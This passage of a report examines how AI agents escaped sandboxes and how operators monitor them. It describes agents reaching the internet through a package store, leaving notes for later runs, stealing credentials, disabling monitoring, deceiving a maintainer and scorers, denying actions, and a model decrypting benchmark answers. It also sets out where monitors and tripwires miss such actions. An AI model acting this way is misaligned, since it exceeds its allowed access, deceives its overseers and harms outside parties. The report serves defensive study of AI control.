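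An easier arrangement is to let runs share only what the operator put there. Anthropic does something like this in Claude Code's cloud environments. Each session starts in a fresh virtual machine, which may begin from a saved copy of the disk. The copy contains whatever the setup script installed and lasts about a week. Packages the agent adds during a session don't carry over to later sessions, so one session can't use the saved disk to leave a file for the next.

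### When an approved service becomes a way out

The software company GitLab argues in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) that people usually judge each entry on an allowlist by what data could leave through it. GitLab says they should also consider what the approved service can reach, because an agent that takes over the service gains the same access. For example, OpenAI's package store could fetch files from the internet, so agents that could make it fetch pages of their choice could reach the internet too.

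The direct block seems to have worked. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls refused an agent that tried to reach the internet from outside its sandbox, and the agent went through the package store instead. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store had failed on the afternoon of 6 July, but agents found another way through within 47 hours of the rebuild.

An agent doesn't always have to break into an intermediary, as Anthropic found when Claude used ordinary link shorteners to get around its limits.

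GitLab recommends blocking the parts of a package store that ordinary downloads never use, such as its administrative functions. It also recommends letting the store contact only the sites whose packages it serves. This second measure would have helped at OpenAI, because even an agent in full control of the store could have reached few outside sites from it. It wouldn't have stopped the message board, which needed no outside connection. It also wouldn't stop an agent from uploading to a package site that accepts uploads, if the store can forward them.

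GitLab sells development tools, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own system. Most public evidence about these controls comes from vendors' descriptions and from incident reports, which mainly cover controls that failed and rarely mention uploads that were blocked.

An operator could get better evidence by running the same tasks against a simulated code host under three network settings (offline, allowlist and read-only). The number of tasks finished under each setting would show how much it hinders that operator's agents, and the number of files left on the host would show how well it stops them from storing files there.

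### What changed after the incidents

Before July, OpenAI varied how strict its sandbox rules were by workload, because some research needed access to web pages or packages. Its August report describes a stricter baseline under which research systems can contact only a small set of approved destinations. The company is also closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private network links. High-risk agents run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. Other technical controls should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

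High-risk work can still use a cached internet service where a specific workflow needs it, and other research can get live pages through the service case by case. Given what agents did through WebCache in May, it matters a lot whether this service can relay writes, but OpenAI's list of changes leaves this unclear. OpenAI has also added alerts for attempts to get around the restrictions, and it describes several of the changes as still in progress.

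AISI announced in August that it was building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, as it had already done for all its other evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. According to Anthropic, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing by late October.

After the configuration error left its agents online, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration alone to keep them offline. Its new rules for cyber evaluations, which it also asks outside testers to follow, allow a sandbox to connect only to the model's API by default. The API keys stay outside the sandbox. Before every evaluation, testers must verify the settings and have the model try to escape under close supervision.

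Anthropic also wants prompts to use the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, the model may mistake the real systems it finds for part of a simulation. The instruction still applies even when the network settings are wrong.

Anthropic's computing clusters also block all outgoing traffic by default, but that change came from a security effort that began in April. Most of that work was in place before the July disclosures. The block didn't protect evaluations run by outside companies. In October, Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported.

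### Realism and isolation in tests

AISI left internet access on because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with a model, and a human attacker can look things up and download tools. A test without internet access may make a model look less dangerous than it is, and developers may then release it with weaker safeguards. AISI describes open internet access as common practice in frontier evaluations at the time. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but acknowledges that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

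Some tests are hard to run offline. BrowseComp, for example, measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. But live web access, though more realistic, can also make scores less accurate. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to such tests leak into papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where a model can come across them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. The risk to accuracy is greater if agents can also find one another's work.

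The strongest reason for isolation is that people outside the test never agreed to take part. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no say in AISI's decision about internet access. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI and Anthropic now hold fairly similar positions on internet access during evaluations. AISI still wants realistic tests but now asks staff to justify a connection. Anthropic favours isolation by default but says some evaluations may need the internet, and that it will consider whether it can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside its task. Both organisations had the incidents themselves, so their positions are partly defences of their own decisions.

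As a reasonable compromise for most cyber tests, testers could install the tools beforehand and provide stored copies of the documentation. An agent could then do much of what AISI wanted without an account on a live site. Testers could keep live access for tests that depend on it, such as whether an agent can find current information. Agents in those tests usually need to read far more than write, so a read-only connection would often be enough.

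## Monitors that watch agents, machines and accounts

A coding agent usually has to upload its finished work, and it can upload a stray PROGRESS.md over the same connection. Even after blocking every connection the job doesn't need, an operator still has to monitor the ones that remain.

### Reading the transcript

A transcript monitor is usually another language model. It has the best chance of any monitor of recognizing the stray repository as a violation, because it can compare the agent's commands and reasoning with the instruction to upload only to the approved branch.

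A monitor told only to look for suspicious behaviour, without being told what the operator allowed, could reasonably treat the upload as good practice. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its monitors look for signs such as deception, cheating, data exfiltration (sending data out without permission), sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. A list of converted files doesn't fit any of these well. But the company's planned rules for escalating alerts also mention "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination", which is much closer to a note left for a later run.

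Before the July incident, OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents. The message boards appeared in research workloads, which had received less attention. OpenAI now aims to cover every workload where a model has tools.

Reading everything carefully is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $300 of model access to analyze each transcript. They went over the same material many times, so a routine monitor should cost far less, but a single transcript could contain millions of tokens.

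Checking in layers can save money. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers in its internal system: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in the numbers inside a model as it runs. People handle the response.

A layered system can reserve its most resource-intensive checks for cases that lighter checks flag, but the misses add up. If a case had to pass through all four layers to reach a person, and each layer independently caught 90% of real cases, only about 66% of real cases would reach a person. OpenAI's layers may not form such a strict sequence, but an operator who builds one should measure the whole sequence as well as each layer.

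### Review before a tool call runs

A transcript monitor may raise an alarm after the file is public, but a tool-call reviewer can act earlier. In the auto-review mode of OpenAI's Codex, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. If such a reviewer checked the agent's attempt to create a public repository, the company could answer the question in seconds.

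The upload might never reach the reviewer, though. If the company has already let the agent run Git and contact GitHub, saving a file there may not require extra permission. OpenAI's agents wrote their May notes with a login they were supposed to have. Asking the user to approve every upload isn't a good solution, since people tend to stop reading a question they see fifty times a day.

### Machines, accounts and tripwires

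Host sensors record which programs start on a machine, which files they open and where they connect. Elastic offers one rule that detects transfers to and from file-hosting services, and another that detects AI tools started with permission checks switched off. The first might flag an upload of PROGRESS.md, but it might also flag every approved upload.

Elastic advises quietening routine alerts based on the machine's role and which program started the activity. The four main alerts it would keep active are for server processes that unexpectedly open a command line or downloader, credential collection, the use of those credentials, and new or AI-related programs that contact unusual destinations. Saving a progress note to GitHub would probably not trigger any of these alerts.

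A sensor is also less useful if the agent can interfere with it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but their access to them is a good reason to keep a monitor's credentials and records somewhere the agent's machine can't reach.

Identity alerts concern who is using an account and from where. Elastic has rules that detect a long-term key used from a new address or a token used from several addresses at once. Rules like these would suit the cases in which OpenAI's agents used strangers' Hugging Face tokens, if someone applied them to Hugging Face's logs. They would be less useful against a new account, which has no history of normal use to compare against.

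A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password or an unused server, that raises an alarm when anything uses it. No legitimate task requires it, so false alarms should be rare. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automated probers that regularly test whether its controls still work. Tripwires are well suited to catching agents that search their surroundings for credentials or a way out, but an agent that only saves PROGRESS.md in the wrong place would probably never touch one.

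### What OpenAI's tests on the July incident show

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to the company's timeline, a Hugging Face machine first exposed internal data early on 11 July, and agents first ran a command there that afternoon. The monitor would therefore have paged the team by the afternoon of 10 July at the latest, about nine days before the alert that started OpenAI's response.

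Agents began posting on the rebuilt package store on the afternoon of 8 July. Even with the new monitor, they might have shared notes for up to two days before anyone received an alert.

OpenAI also tried its auto-review model on a set of runs from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

These results are encouraging, but the July incident was an easy test in one important respect, because so many agents were misbehaving at once. Fifty-three agents posted on the main message board in its first three hours. A monitor that caught only one misbehaving agent in 18 would still have had about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, assuming its chance of catching each agent was independent. If a single agent had saved a single file, the same monitor would have had less than a 6% chance of catching it.

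OpenAI also made these assessments with hindsight, and the next incident may involve a different kind of site and no talk of cheating.

The report gives no false-positive rate for either monitor, so readers can't tell a good monitor from one that flags almost everything. A monitor that paged the security team about every run would also have paged it before the breach. Unauthorised storage is probably rare enough that even a 1% false-positive rate would produce mostly false alarms, and staff who get mostly false alarms are likely to assume a real one is false too.

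According to its October post, OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and uses red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat a system. For stored notes, an audit would be especially useful if reviewers checked a random sample of the runs that the monitors had not flagged. They could then estimate how many unauthorised uploads the monitors had missed, which they can't do from a test on a famous break-in.

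### Half an hour to decide

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The new default is to pause when in doubt. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised letting the ExploitGym run continue. The new default might not have changed that advice, because they could have decided that a hacking test scanning a network was a false alarm, but it would have required them to reach a firm conclusion.

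The events of 19 July give an idea of what a quick pause could be worth.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | What happened | What the present targets would require |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raised an alert | |
| 12:33 | | Staff have received the notification |
| 13:03 | | Staff pause the activity unless they have shown the alert to be false |
| 14:43 | Agents stole credentials and read stored secrets | |
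| 15:59 | Agents took control of an underlying machine | |
| 17:37 | Responders began stopping the runs | |

A pause at 13:03 would have come an hour and 40 minutes before the secrets were stolen. This comparison favors the new targets, because OpenAI set them for its reasoning monitors, while the alert on 19 July came from a different tool. Responders also connected that alert with a particular test only later, and until then they couldn't know which run to pause.

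OpenAI is therefore building tools to stop runs by type of workload, agent or test, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds when paged. It also plans to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and notify affected outsiders.

An alert that nobody can act on mainly gives later investigators a better timeline. A flag also prevents more if it stops the run than if it only blocks one action. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 60% chance of catching each unauthorised upload. An agent that tries three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one file through if each flag only blocks the upload, and a 40% chance if the first flag ends the run.

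Pausing the update of an old web application wastes a few minutes, but pausing a large training run can waste a lot of expensive computing time. Staff will be reluctant to use their authority to stop a run if most alerts turn out to be false, so the missing false-positive rate affects the response as well as the detection.

Severity ratings can also delay action. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's October disclosure about two agents that weakened safety monitoring during routine work, one of which denied it. OpenAI gave neither case its highest rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team, and neither run stopped automatically. The company had also seen several cases in which the monitors covered an agent but not the workloads it launched.

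OpenAI requires its auto-review model for all internal Codex use and has since specifically instructed the model to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate for each category of workload, and to shut down workloads that do not meet this requirement.

If these cases didn't justify paging someone immediately, a to-do list in the wrong repository wouldn't either, and it could reasonably wait until the next morning. But whoever deals with it needs the authority to cancel the agent's credential and have the file removed, because stopping the run leaves both in place.

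### How far to trust the transcript

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Neither report explains how both statements can be true. OpenAI's monitors may use a different copy of the record, or the two groups may define an effect on the logs differently.

Missing activity was a more common problem. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, often because its sandbox had reset, and an unknown share ended early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. That was enough to understand a campaign of 70,000 messages, but a single file upload could fall in the missing part.

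The transcripts also gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run. The investigators had to reconstruct the times in between, and they checked their method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI found. An operator who wants to match an upload in a network log to the run that made it should record the time of every action from the beginning.

The agents were unusually frank in their reasoning about wanting to deceive the automated scorer, and they seemed to assume that it wouldn't read this reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the frankness may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. If a developer punished models for incriminating thoughts, the models might learn to leave those thoughts out but continue the behaviour, and the monitor would lose some of its best evidence. OpenAI's October post also discusses how to monitor agents without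 giving them a reason to hide their behaviour.

AI agents can make careless mistakes when they analyze transcripts, even candid ones. One of the investigators' analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while. They believe a human given enough time would have avoided most of them, but no human team could have read so much in six days.

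An operator can catch gaps and mistakes in the transcript by comparing it with a record that the agent can't change, such as a network log kept on another machine. If the log shows an upload that is missing from the transcript, the operator should investigate.

### What service providers can check

Providers can search their sites and logs for leaked credentials, automated accounts and unusual repositories.

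Leaked credentials are probably the easiest thing to monitor. The 14 working Hugging Face tokens that agents found on 10 July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, and anyone holding them could write to the site. A provider knows what its own tokens look like, so it can search public files for them and cancel any it finds. For years, GitHub has scanned public repositories for other companies' tokens as well as its own, and alerted the issuers. Such a scan wouldn't find an agent's notes, but it would make it harder for agents to save notes under other people's names. OpenAI doesn't say how long the 14 tokens had been public, so it's unclear whether a scan would have found them before the agents did.

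A provider can look for signs of automation, such as accounts that post faster than a person could type, or many new accounts from one address. On a site for programmers, though, a lot of automation is legitimate, and a company's approved coding agent may look much like one that has opened an account without permission. It would be more useful to know whether a person or organisation will take responsibility for the account.

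Hugging Face's July disclosure is about finding an intruder in the company's internal systems, and it doesn't describe a check for accounts run by agents. Providers may be reluctant to publish such checks because the details would help people avoid them, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how well the checks work.

A repository may stand out because of how visitors use it. If the program that agents left on Hugging Face's machines checked a public dataset every five seconds, it would have made 17,280 requests a day from each machine. Hugging Face could in principle have noticed that its own machines were requesting the dataset more often than any other visitor. But a later run that reads PROGRESS.md once would make only a single ordinary request.

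Account owners can also help. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. If an agent has saved a dataset to an account, the owner may be the only person who can tell at a glance that it doesn't belong there.

So far, providers and AI laboratories have mostly cooperated after something went wrong. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials on 20 July, and AISI and GitHub cleaned up together after AISI's test. A laboratory could instead tell a provider in advance which network addresses and accounts its tests use, and give it a phone number to call. The provider then wouldn't have to recognise an agent from its behaviour, at least when the agent kept to those addresses.

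After its trouble with commercial models' safety filters, Hugging Face also advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an incident.

### The privacy cost

A provider would have to inspect its customers' files to find an agent's notes in a private repository. Most of those customers would have done nothing wrong, and many use a private repository so that strangers won't read their files. Checking account activity, such as where a login came from, is less intrusive but gives little evidence of whether a file is an unauthorised progress note.

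An operator's own monitors can also expose more than the agent's work. In one of the October cases that Zorz describes, a researcher had asked an agent to use employee feedback from a Slack channel. A monitor that reads the whole transcript of such a job may read that feedback. On a developer's laptop, a proxy that decrypts web traffic may pick up personal messages and passwords.

Giving agents their own machines and accounts would let the operator monitor them closely while recording much less of what the people working with them do. The operator still needs to limit access to the stored transcripts, because they can contain working credentials.

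Deleting transcripts after a few weeks would reduce the risk further, but it would also make older intrusions harder to find. Anthropic found a January intrusion only in August, using transcripts that a 30-day limit would have deleted.
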